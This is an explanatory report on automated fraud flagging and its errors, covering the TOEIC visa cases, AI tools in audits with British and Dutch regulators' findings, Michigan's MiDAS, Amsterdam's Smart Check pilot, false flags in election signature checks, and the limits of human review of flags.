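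In law, the Home Office always had to prove dishonesty on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026) traces how the tribunals applied this standard, which they did in three steps in 2016. The Home Office first had to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The candidate then had to offer a plausible innocent explanation. If they did, the Home Office had to show that the explanation was probably false. That year, the tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the voice evidence and held that it only narrowly passed the first step.

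By 2022 the Upper Tribunal considered the evidence "amply sufficient". It insisted that the burden of proof never shifts, but it also said that people who merely asserted their honesty were very unlikely to win, and many candidates had little else to offer. Good English did not clear them, because a competent speaker might still have cheated out of fear or lack of confidence.

The tribunal used a version of the base-rate argument when it held that an accusation of fraud is more plausible if thousands of other people certainly committed the same fraud. Suppose ETS's process caught 80 per cent of proxy tests and wrongly judged 3 per cent of honest tests to be fraudulent. Over 99 per cent of its findings of cheating would be correct at a centre where nine tests in ten were fraudulent, but only about 58 per cent would be correct at a centre where one in 20 was.

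So a voice match deserved much more trust at some centres than at others. There was independent evidence against a few centres, such as undercover film, seized records and confessions, but the Home Office had investigated only 20 colleges by 2019. Elsewhere, the main sign that a centre was corrupt could be its number of voice matches, and using that number to support each match would count the same evidence twice.

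### The disputes in 2026

The 2022 ruling made appeals harder to win. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that lower tribunals could not ignore it, although they could still believe a particular candidate. Meanwhile, some people who had won their appeals began to sue the Home Office for damages. A law firm representing 23 of them proposed a group settlement scheme, but the Home Office said it was "too soon", according to The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024).

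When these claims reached the High Court, the Home Office again alleged that the claimants had cheated. On 10 June 2026 Mrs Justice Heather Williams ruled that it could not repeat the allegation against Naveed Khan and Ashiqur Rahman, who had both won their appeals. Later tribunal rulings had not changed the law, and the Home Office had chosen not to challenge their wins at the time. The judge also held that the High Court could not treat the tribunal's findings about other candidates as evidence, as Garden Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the claimants, explains in *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office against successful TOEIC appellants*.

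The third claimant, Mosaraf Hossain, lost. He had never used his TOEIC result in a visa application, but his university removed him from his degree course in 2014 after the Home Office accused him of cheating. A tribunal dismissed his appeal in April 2019, but the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision and sent the case back for a new hearing, due that November. The day before the hearing, the Home Office granted him permission to stay, which ended the tribunal's power to decide the case. He and his lawyer went anyway, hoping to clear his name. No tribunal ruling on the accusation remains in force, and the Home Office may still accuse him of cheating. In this respect, he is worse off than the two men whose appeals the Home Office fought and lost.

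In a follow-up ruling, the judge removed passages from the Home Office's rewritten defences that still implied Khan and Rahman had committed fraud. According to Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences in Hossain v Home Office*, the Home Office could describe the evidence it had when it made its decisions, but could not present the tribunal's conclusions in other cases as established fact.

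Winning an appeal has not always led to permanent residence either. The Home Office refused it to another man, Md Shahadat Hossain, even though a tribunal had found the accusation of deception unproved. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that he qualified after ten years of lawful residence. The Home Office appealed, and the case came to court on 16 July 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The King on the Application of Md Shahadat Hossain* (2026).

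## What happens when auditors rely on AI?

In a company audit, the main danger is that the software misses a fraud, which may then go unnoticed for years, whereas the students in Britain's English-test scandal knew they had been accused. Britain's six largest audit firms test their tools before using them, but when the regulator asked in 2024, none had formally measured whether the tools made audits better. Public bodies also use software to check benefit claims, and a mistake can put an honest claimant under suspicion. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Amsterdam carefully tested a welfare model and then dropped it.

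### From samples to whole ledgers

A company's directors prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that there is no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because an auditor can do everything the standards require and still miss a well-hidden fraud.

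Auditors have traditionally relied on samples because they can't check everything. They compare some of a company's invoices or contracts with other evidence, such as delivery notes and bank statements, and judge the rest from the results. A random sample will usually catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 20 entries in a ledger of a million are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 has only a 0.2 per cent chance of including any of them. Auditors therefore also pick out entries that are large or look odd.

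Software can look at every entry in a ledger. EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of ledger data a year, according to Alkan (2026), a business journalist. That averages nearly nine million lines for each of the firm's roughly 160,000 audits. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* reported that KPMG has a tool that scores millions of transactions and flags the anomalies, and that Deloitte uses AI to review board minutes and complex contracts.

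In April 2026 EY handed part of its audit work to AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own. Alkan reports that they can help assign tasks, send requests to the client and answer questions about the audit with references to the source. EY planned to add agents later that year to gather evidence and prepare working papers.

An AI tool can score every entry while the auditor checks only a small fraction of them. Suppose the tool ranks the million entries by how unusual they look, and the auditor investigates the top 1,000, which include 12 of the 20 fraudulent ones. Only 1.2 per cent of the flags are correct, but this could still be an excellent result, because one fake invoice can expose a whole scheme and a false flag takes only some of the auditor's time. Nobody has compared the other 999,000 entries with an invoice or a bank statement, and they will include any fraud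 that looks like the company's ordinary business.

### Firms counted users, not mistakes

For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, asked the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they test and monitor their automated tools. The tools range from ordinary data analysis to trained models that search all of a company's ledger entries for unusual patterns.

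All six firms tested tools before auditors used them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to work out how many licences to buy.

The FRC also found that only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in its approval paperwork, although others put them in training material. Some older tools had never been through the formal approval process. The firms accepted that their existing checks might not cover the risks of AI, and planned to change them. The evidence dates from 2024, so practice may have improved since.

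The firms told the regulator they wanted to develop better monitoring. Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, told Accountancy Age that AI's effect on quality was "a subjective matter". She said KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of its tools and was close to its target of giving AI to every auditor for every engagement.

Audit quality has no single agreed measure, as Jefferis says, but adoption figures would look the same whether a tool was finding frauds or missing them. A firm could learn more by planting false entries in copies of old ledgers and counting how many its auditors found with and without the tool. According to Alkan, EY now says it monitors its AI for "model drift", a gradual change in how a model behaves. Such monitoring can show that a tool has become worse, but not how many frauds it missed to begin with.

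### Britain's guidance on generative AI

In March 2026 the regulator, the FRC, published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* on tools that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The guidance sorts the risks to an audit into three categories.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| **Deficient output** | The tool leaves something important out of a summary, or invents it |
| **Misuse of a sound output** | The auditor mistakes a summary of the leases in some contracts for a summary of everything in them, and overlooks other obligations |
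| **Non-compliant methodology** | The firm overestimates how much the tool's results prove, so its audits fall short of the standards |

The guidance suggests four kinds of safeguard: careful design, testing before approval, training and rules for staff, and human review. A firm can rely more on one and less on another. For instance, if a tool does consistently well in tests, people may not need to review its output as closely.

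The FRC accepts a higher risk of mistakes by the tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch a misstatement. This makes sense because an imperfect search of 2,000 contracts may well find more than a perfect reading of 25. But a firm needs to know roughly how often the tool is wrong to judge whether using it improves the audit.

One of the guidance's examples is an imaginary tool that chooses which contracts an auditor should test. Companies sometimes record revenue too early or record too much of it, and the terms of a contract help to show how much they had really earned. The tool works in stages:

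1. Software splits each contract into numbered sections.
2. A language model picks out terms that may signal a risk, such as a bonus or a refund.
3. The model judges less obvious matters, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time.
4. A calculator combines these signs into a risk score, using weights set by people.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

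The model must cite the sections it relied on and refer uncertain cases to a person. But the auditor checks only whether the output as a whole fits what they know about the company, not how the model classified each contract. The guidance is stricter in its other example, where a tool summarises board minutes and the auditor must also read the minutes.

Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts and has misstated the revenue from 40 of them. An AI tool selects 150 contracts for the auditor to test, including 30 of the 40. The auditor finds all 30, so the test looks successful, but ten misstatements remain among the 1,850 contracts that nobody tested. Even if the auditor also tested 100 of those at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten would be only about 43 per cent.

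The imaginary firm trains its auditors to watch for signs that the tool has underrated the other contracts, and it may have other checks on revenue. But its main evidence about missed contracts comes from the tests it ran before approving the tool. The FRC calls performance in those tests "a good proxy" for performance in real audits. That holds only if the test contracts resemble the client's, so the firm tests the tool on contracts from different industries and with different wording. It also tests whether the model flags ambiguous cases for human review, which is sensible because language models can sound confident when they are wrong.

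The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the guidance, stresses that the human auditor is always accountable. It adds that the guidance was not a response to faults the regulator had found in audits. Mark Babington, who heads the regulator's work on standards, said, "You can't blame it on the box." He said responsibility lies with audit partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, and not with the AI's developers, according to Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

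### What Dutch inspectors saw

The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, visited 13 audit firms to see how auditors had used their tools in practice. Its inspectors examined audit files and the firms' own controls for *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025).

At several firms, auditors used software to compare movements of goods with bank payments, to confirm that a company's sales were real and belonged to the right year. The software found outliers that the auditors should have investigated under the threshold set in advance. They did not follow up all the material ones, and they did not check external delivery notes to see whether the goods had been shipped. Any fraud among the neglected outliers would have been missed, even though the software had flagged them.

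Inspectors also describe a generative AI tool that presented a conclusion so convincingly that the auditor put it straight into the audit file. The tool did not make clear which data it used or how it reached the conclusion. People often accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and the AFM thinks this risk is greater when the machine writes like a person.

Other problems arose before the software ran, when some auditors took data from client systems with weak controls and did not resolve the resulting doubts about its reliability. As with Indonesia's tally sheets, accurate software can still produce wrong results if the records it reads are false.

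The regulator, the AFM, groups its 12 recommendations, or "building blocks", into four layers. It advises firms to get their risk management in order first, then the quality of their data, then their use of ordinary tools, and only then to turn to generative AI. When firms use generative AI, the AFM wants them to keep data secure, be able to verify or reproduce the results, and leave the auditor responsible for those results. It praises a tool that makes checking quick by showing the information the auditor is looking for beside an extract from the source document.

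Dutch firms' monitoring was also limited. On average, they had actual usage data for 20 per cent of their tools, only estimates of how often auditors used another 74 per cent, and no information for the other 6 per cent. The regulator made AI tools in audits a priority for its supervision in 2026, Alkan reports.

Inspections published in 2026 don't settle whether AI is making audits better or worse, because many other things changed over the same period. In Britain, 79 per cent of the 116 audits that the regulator inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports continuing problems in areas that need a lot of judgement, such as revenue and the valuation of assets. It describes new technology as both an opportunity and a risk.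 Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that American inspectors saw audit quality improve across a broad range of firms in 2025.

### Michigan's automatic accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS used fixed rules, not a trained model, to compare claimants' statements with employers' reports, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud.

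One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a 13-week quarter. If somebody earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits, the averaging would show earnings of $500 in every week, including the seven weeks without work, so a truthful claim would look dishonest.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

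After lawsuits and criticism, the agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed the findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015 and published the results in 2017.

| How the agency had decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore overturned about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent of the total. If its review was correct, the fully automatic findings had a precision of 15 per cent. The imaginary exam monitor described earlier had the same precision, but its flags only told staff which videos to watch, whereas Michigan treated the automatic flags as verdicts.

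Some of the people cleared may still have received money they were not entitled to, because claimants make honest mistakes. But fraud requires intent, and the software counted a mismatch or a lack of response as evidence of intent. A higher threshold would not have fixed this, because the rules did not test for intent. The lower error rate in the second group may be partly due to the staff involved, but those cases may also have already been different.

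Some of the accused went bankrupt. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the agency for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

### Amsterdam's careful pilot

Amsterdam wanted a model that would treat welfare applicants more fairly than its existing checks. The model, called Smart Check, scored each new application and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. A member of staff then looked into each flagged case, so a flag did not by itself stop anyone's benefits. MIT Technology Review, the journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together in 2025, with access to the model and the city's test results.

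The designers took precautions that Michigan had not taken. They used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project.

Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In their tests, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality or a non-Western background more often than others. The training data did not include nationality, but other characteristics can be linked to it, and the past investigations reflected whom staff had chosen to suspect. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which greatly reduced the difference.

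In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over three months. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the reverse of its earlier bias. It also flagged more applicants than the city's caseworkers did and was no better at picking the cases that deserved investigation. The city had hoped for fewer needless investigations, so it ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

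A trial of this size gives only a rough measure of bias. Suppose the model flagged 80 women and 80 men, and in the long run half of the flags in each group would be wrong. The shares of wrong flags would still differ by at least ten percentage points in more than one in five such trials, purely by chance. The reversal may therefore have been partly luck. But the city could justify stopping without proving bias, because the model had not outperformed the people it was meant to help.

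Dropping the model kept Amsterdam from using it across the city before anyone had shown that it was an improvement. It did not make the city's welfare checks fair, because the caseworkers remained, with whatever biases they had.

### Who notices a mistake, and who pays for it?

In a company audit, a false flag wastes the auditor's time and annoys the client, so both want fewer of them. When the software misses a fraud, nobody complains at the time. The managers responsible stay quiet, and their honest colleagues are glad to have a favourable opinion. Investors may lose their money years later. An audit firm that judges its software by everyday experience will therefore hear mostly about false flags and be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging. That makes the audit cheaper but lets more fraud through.

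Clients add to this pressure when they expect AI to lower the price. In February 2026 KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to accept a lower fee, arguing that AI would make the work cheaper, according to Scottish Financial News. In a draft ethics statement issued in June, British accountancy bodies warned against using AI to cut costs at the expense of quality, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*.

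Selling the technology to clients creates another conflict of interest. Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, reported that the regulator warned firms in November not to overhype their AI to sell extra services. A firm that has promoted its software to a client will find it awkward to admit that the software missed something.

Missing a fraud can be very expensive for an audit firm if the fraud is later discovered. EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. EY has since pledged $2 billion to improve its audits, according to Accountancy Age. The threat of such a scandal gives firms a reason to look for missed frauds, but a scandal is unlikely on any particular audit, while the cost of investigating another hundred flags is immediate.

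A falsely accused benefit claimant, by contrast, usually notices quickly and has good reason to complain. But Michigan sent its questions to accounts that nobody read, and people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money. Complaints achieve little if the agency gains from its mistakes. The state fund that received Michigan's penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016, so for a while the false accusations looked like a successful campaign against fraud.

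Amsterdam had better incentives. Each false flag used up an investigator's time and brought in no penalty payment. The city had also decided what the model needed to achieve before the pilot began, which made failure harder to explain away. Dutch politicians also had a recent warning in the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the national government in 2021 after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

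Complaints can correct wrongful flags, but not missed cases. A benefits agency that relaxed its rules until nobody objected would not know how much fraud it was missing. An audit firm that counts only how many people use its software is in roughly the same position. To find out what they are missing, either would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases, which claimants and clients have no reason to request.

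## How do false alarms affect trust in the result?

A false alarm can damage trust in an election even if officials later correct it. A person who was wrongly flagged may stop trusting the election office, and others who hear of the mistake may doubt the whole count. The losing side may add up the flags and present the total as evidence of fraud. Each reaction weakens the result's legitimacy, meaning people's willingness to accept it as binding even if they lost.

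In survey experiments, election technology that works has had little effect on trust, but telling people they can't challenge an AI's decisions has lowered it. False alarms threaten trust more in a close election, because they can outnumber the votes in the winner's margin. In 2026 the FBI considered using AI to check the signatures on about 150,000 mail ballots from Fulton County, Georgia. Donald Trump had lost the state in 2020 by 11,779 votes.

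### People who know they did nothing wrong

Officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, rejected a ballot from a voter named Kennedy after deciding that the signature on his envelope and an electronic scribble on file came from different people. He found out weeks later. "It made absolutely no sense to me," he told Votebeat (2024), a news site about election administration. People made this comparison, but his complaint would be the same if software had made it. He knew that he had signed, so figures about the average accuracy of signature checks were unlikely to reassure him.

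We can't tell from one story how often this happens or how long the distrust lasts. Many false flags never reach the people concerned. In North Carolina's trial, county boards cleared nearly all the flagged ballots without asking the voters to do anything, whereas officials in West Bengal sent millions of notices. The number of people with a grievance depends less on how many flags the software raises than on how many lead to a summons, a penalty or a lost vote.

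People also seem to care a lot about whether they can challenge a decision. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare and bail. Some described officials doing the work, some described an AI system doing it with clear benefits, and some described the same benefits but added a drawback, such as the difficulty of challenging the AI's decisions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions.

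| Description | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI does it, with benefits, but its decisions are hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |

Describing the benefits raised trust by half a point, but saying that decisions were hard to challenge lowered it by more than that. However, no description said that human officials' decisions were hard to challenge, so participants may have disliked such decisions whoever made them. They were also judging imaginary cases, and someone who has lost a vote or a visa may react much more strongly.

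### What onlookers make of the technology

Most people see only their own small part of an election and depend on news reports for the rest. Americans are much more confident about their own vote than about the process nationwide, according to the MIT Election Lab, a research centre. A mistake like those on Indonesia's results website can therefore shape the opinion of millions who never had a problem at their own polling station.

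When nothing goes wrong, the technology itself seems to have little effect on trust. Murray and Albert (*In cyber we trust?*, 2025) asked 800 American adults to read about voters checking in at a polling station and rate the election's legitimacy from 0 to 10. Replacing a paper list of voters with an electronic one lowered the rating by about 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Identifying voters by face or fingerprint changed it by only 0.05 points, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of half a point in either direction.

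The analysis excluded the more than 40 per cent of participants who failed a check on whether they had taken in the description. Voters who pay as little attention to real polling stations would presumably react even less. Participants who rated the procedure one point fairer also rated the election about 0.8 points more legitimate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment did not vary fairness separately, and people who already trust elections will tend to rate both highly.

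*Signed, Sealed, Counted*, the experimental study of signature checks, found that participants trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally. When a check went wrong, they blamed election officials more than the algorithm, although this depended on the type of mistake and the participant's party. An election office that automates its checks may therefore still be blamed for wrongly rejecting a ballot.

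Other research found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after each makes a similar mistake. The two findings are compatible, since a voter can decide the software is useless and also hold the official who bought it responsible.

### When people prefer a machine

An automated check may increase trust where people suspect the officials. Murray and Albert cite a field experiment in Afghanistan by Berman and colleagues, in which technology that reduced election fraud also improved attitudes towards the government. Murray and Albert's own American results were different, which fits the idea that a check on officials helps more where people trust them less, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

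Some voters may have a particular reason to distrust human checkers. When signature checks reject more ballots from some ethnic groups than from others, people often attribute the difference to the voters, for example to language barriers. Herndon, Oskooii and Rios (2026), in *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors?*, used Washington State's ballot records to test whether the people judging the signatures might be responsible instead. A voter who suspects such bias might reasonably prefer software that compares only the shapes of the strokes. But software can be biased too, and the election offices that Reuters asked in 2020 had not checked theirs for bias.

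Americans sometimes trust machines more than people in elections. In AP-NORC's *Voters have more confidence in an accurate vote count* (2024), a poll taken before that year's presidential election, registered voters had more confidence in voting machines that print a paper record than in ballots counted by hand. However, these machines are used to count votes, not to flag wrongdoing, and people can check the count against the paper record.

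Trust in the software also depends on the reputation of the human alternative. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021) reviews earlier research and concludes that people mostly prefer humans they regard as experts to automated systems, even when the experts make worse decisions. If one party's supporters see election officials as experts and the other's see them as partisans, the same software could lose the first group's trust and gain the second's.

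### Does being watched keep people honest?

A monitor could also make a result more trustworthy by discouraging fraud. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested this with 170 students in Germany. Each student secretly drew a numbered card and reported the number, and one winner per session received €15 times the number reported. Almost everyone drew a 2, worth €30, but could claim a 6, worth €90. Either a person or a computer then checked the report, with the same odds in both cases. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40 per cent chance of a penalty, which cut the prize to €15.

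When students knew the rules of the check, 48 per cent lied to the human auditor and 49 per cent to the machine. When the rules were secret, 47 per cent of those facing the machine (18 of 38) claimed the maximum, compared with 21 per cent of those facing a person (nine of 43). These groups were small, but the result suggests that institutions may not deter cheats by keeping a machine monitor's rules secret.

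Neither auditor in this experiment punished an honest student, but real monitors do flag innocent people. Suppose a flag always leads to a penalty, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest people. Honesty then lowers the risk of a penalty by 85 percentage points. If the monitor instead flags 40 per cent of honest people, honesty lowers the risk by only 50 points. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as trust, because people have less to gain from following the rules.

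### The FBI and Fulton County's envelopes

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents raided the election warehouse of Fulton County, a Democratic stronghold and Georgia's most populous county (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). They took about 700 boxes of records from the 2020 election, including roughly 150,000 mail ballots, about 116,000 of them for Joe Biden. Trump, who was president again by then, had long claimed without evidence that fraud cost him the election.

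Three counts, one of them by hand, had already confirmed Biden's victory in Georgia, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. But a recount can't show who signed a ballot envelope, because it would still count a ballot that somebody else had sent in. Conservative activists claimed that Fulton County officials had wilfully ignored the rules on checking signatures. An independent monitor and the States United Democracy Center, a non-profit group, examined the claims and concluded they were false.

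In July ProPublica reported that the FBI had explored using AI to compare signatures on ballot envelopes with those on other election documents, such as registration forms. It cited internal communications and an FBI technology specialist. The bureau had considered commercial products such as those sold by OpenAI and Anthropic. Signature-matching experts, including an executive at the software vendor Parascript, thought general-purpose AI was unlikely to be accurate enough.

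The internal communications suggested that the FBI would compare each envelope with a single registration signature, although the specialist said it might add others, such as those from driving licences. The specialist thought the analysis could be "somewhat accurate" with enough data, but said the result would depend on the threshold and that it was "up to the builder of the system to define the guidelines."

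The threshold determines how many envelopes staff have to look at in a county election office, but in this investigation it would have determined how much apparent fraud the FBI found. Bureau staff felt political pressure to find fraud, and some of them tried to reduce that pressure by pointing out that nobody had used signature comparison on this scale to investigate it. The specialist said colleagues expected the search to continue "whether they find anything or not".

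The FBI was still discussing the plan in late June, but ProPublica could not establish its status after that. The wider investigation continued, and the bureau assigned 260 analysts about 708 record checks each, or some 184,000 in total. Seven months after the raid, the Justice Department had released no evidence of wrongdoing.

On 20 November agents interviewed Richard Barron, Fulton's former elections director. He said they seemed to want to "nail somebody on a record-keeping error", according to *Trump’s FBI is still probing Fulton County’s 2020 election results* (Mock, 2026), published by the Democratic-leaning site Democracy Docket. Four days later a judge ordered the county to give Georgia's State Election Board a digital copy of the seized ballots and other records, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). Neither of these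 later reports mentions the signature plan, so the FBI may have dropped it or may still be working on it. If the board's copy includes the envelopes, the board could run its own signature check.

### When false flags outnumber the margin

Suppose the FBI's software flagged envelopes at the rate seen in North Carolina's trial, about 10.7 per cent. It would flag about 16,000 of the 150,000 envelopes, over 4,000 more than Trump's losing margin, even if every voter had signed their own envelope. The real rate could be much higher or lower, depending on the software, the images and the threshold.

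Comparing the number of flagged ballots with the margin of victory overstates how much the flags could have affected the result, because some of the flagged voters would have backed Trump. The table assumes that all the mail ballots not cast for Biden went to Trump and that the software flagged both candidates' voters at the same rate.

| Share of envelopes flagged | Biden ballots flagged | Trump ballots flagged | Biden's net loss if officials discarded them all |
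|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 12,400 | 3,600 | 8,800 |
| 14.4% | 16,700 | 4,900 | 11,800 |
| 50% | 58,000 | 17,000 | 41,000 |

If officials had thrown out every flagged ballot, Biden would still have won by about 3,000 votes at North Carolina's rate, but his lead would have disappeared at 14.4 per cent. The 50 per cent row matches the share of signatures that the software did not approve in Larimer County, Colorado, in 2020. Whoever set the threshold could therefore, without finding any forgeries, decide whether the flags appeared to overturn the election.

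Small differences between groups of voters matter too. If the software flagged 12 per cent of Biden's voters and 6.3 per cent of Trump's, the overall rate would still be 10.7 per cent, but Biden's net loss of votes would equal his margin of victory. Nobody could measure this difference directly, because officials separate ballots from their signed envelopes to keep votes secret.

Let N be the number of genuine ballots checked, f the false-positive rate and M the winner's margin. False flags outnumber the margin when N·f is greater than M. Discarding the flagged ballots changes the winner only if N·f·d is greater than M, where d is the winner's lead among the flagged ballots divided by the number of flagged ballots. In the illustration, d is about 0.55. If the flagged voters mostly supported the loser, d is negative and discarding their ballots would increase the winner's lead.

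The same false-positive rate can be harmless in one election and dangerous in another, depending on the margin of victory. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of a million ballots produces 10,000 false flags. That hardly matters if the winner is 200,000 votes ahead, but if the winner is only 5,000 ahead, the false flags are double the lead.

A possible error too small to change the result can still prolong a dispute. During a machine recount, Fulton County scanned over 3,000 ballots twice, and state officials could not establish whether it had also counted them twice. Even if all of them had been counted twice and were for Biden, they would not account for his lead of 11,779 votes. Salleigh Grubbs, a Republican member of the State Election Board, was still asking about the ballots in 2026.

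### Would publishing error rates in advance help?

An election office could announce before the vote how many false alarms it expects. UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication* describes a survey experiment with 10,000 Americans and reports that a short early message from officials can help maintain trust when results are late. The same approach might work less well for false alarms, because people may accept a late result more readily than a list of suspect ballots.

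The wording would matter, because participants in *Signed, Sealed, Counted* had no clear idea of the confidence threshold for rejecting a ballot. A statement that the software has "a 10.7 per cent false-positive rate" would probably mean little to them. Officials could instead say that they expect the software to flag about 16,000 ballots, nearly all from genuine voters. If the losing side later publicised the 16,000 flags, journalists could point out that officials had expected about that many.

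Such a forecast could explain a large number of flags but could not rule out fraud. North Carolina's trial covered only 2,235 ballots, so chance leaves its flag rate uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way. For 150,000 similar envelopes, that means about 14,000 to 18,000 flags. The total could stay within that range even with several hundred forgeries, and a batch of poor scans could push it well outside.

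Being open about a system's flaws could also reduce trust at first. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, the drawbacks of an AI system outweighed its benefits when participants were told about both. An office might still prefer a small loss of confidence before the vote to a large one afterwards, but nobody seems to have tested that trade-off with false alarms.

Fulton County could not have protected itself this way, because the FBI would be running the software, six years after the vote. The FBI would have to measure the error rate itself, on envelopes that it knew to be genuine and that were as old and as badly scanned as Fulton's. It would also need to publish the threshold before running the software on the seized envelopes, so that nobody could choose it after seeing how many envelopes would be flagged.

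## Does having a person review each flag solve the problem?

Companies that sell monitoring software usually answer complaints about false flags by saying that the software only flags and a person decides. When US senators asked Proctorio about its exam monitoring, it replied that "our software does not make any determinations about breaches of exam integrity", according to EFF. The Election Commission of India defended its notices in West Bengal similarly, although officials there were signing thousands a day.

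Ben Green (2021), who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide this oversight, and that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can buy unreliable software on the grounds that somebody will check its output. When the software gets something wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved it.

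Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. In a policy brief on the European Union's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm. Neither argument rules out that review sometimes works.

### The reviewer makes mistakes too

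When most flags are false, reviewers have to reject nearly all the false ones for their findings to be reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 exam candidates, the monitor flagged 90 cheats and 495 honest people. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the correct flags but also 20 per cent of the false ones. They would find 81 cheats and 99 honest candidates guilty, so most of those found guilty would still be innocent. If they confirmed only 2 per cent of the false flags, they would find about ten honest candidates guilty, and 89 per cent of their guilty findings would be correct.

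To review a flag properly, a person needs enough time to look at the record and enough skill to interpret it. They also need evidence beyond the flag itself, such as the full video or the candidate's explanation. They must be free to disagree with the software, and clearing somebody must not be more trouble for them than confirming the flag. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that overseers need self-control and intentions that fit their role, which would rule out a reviewer who only wants to empty the queue.

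### Reviews that never happened

In May 2021 the exam company ProctorU stopped selling monitoring that relied on AI alone. Its customers were supposed to review the flagged recordings, but ProctorU (2021) said they had looked at only about 11 per cent. The company added that AI could wrongly flag a student who kept rubbing their eyes or whose dog barked. From then on, a trained person would monitor or review every session. ProctorU already sold human monitoring, so it had a commercial reason to stress these failings, but it was also giving up a product.

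ProctorU also cited an audit at the University of Iowa, which used Proctorio, where instructors had reviewed just 14 per cent of flagged sessions. Miller (2020) reported in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* that this figure covered only the courses of the 73 per cent of instructors who had declined to have a university department review the alerts for them. The department reviewed more than 90 per cent of alerts in the courses it handled, and the university then made department review the default.

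It is unclear what happened to the flags that nobody reviewed. EFF believed that instructors were punishing students without watching the videos, perhaps in most cases. Iowa's auditors worried that cheating was going undetected. Both are possible, since an instructor who never opens a recording can ignore the flag or act on it.

The amount of work explains much of the neglect. If an exam board has 3,000 flags and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, or about 29 weeks for one person working 35 hours a week. With only 100 hours available, staff can spend two minutes on each flag or review a tenth of them properly. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for 150 students could take nine hours, which is less than four minutes per student.

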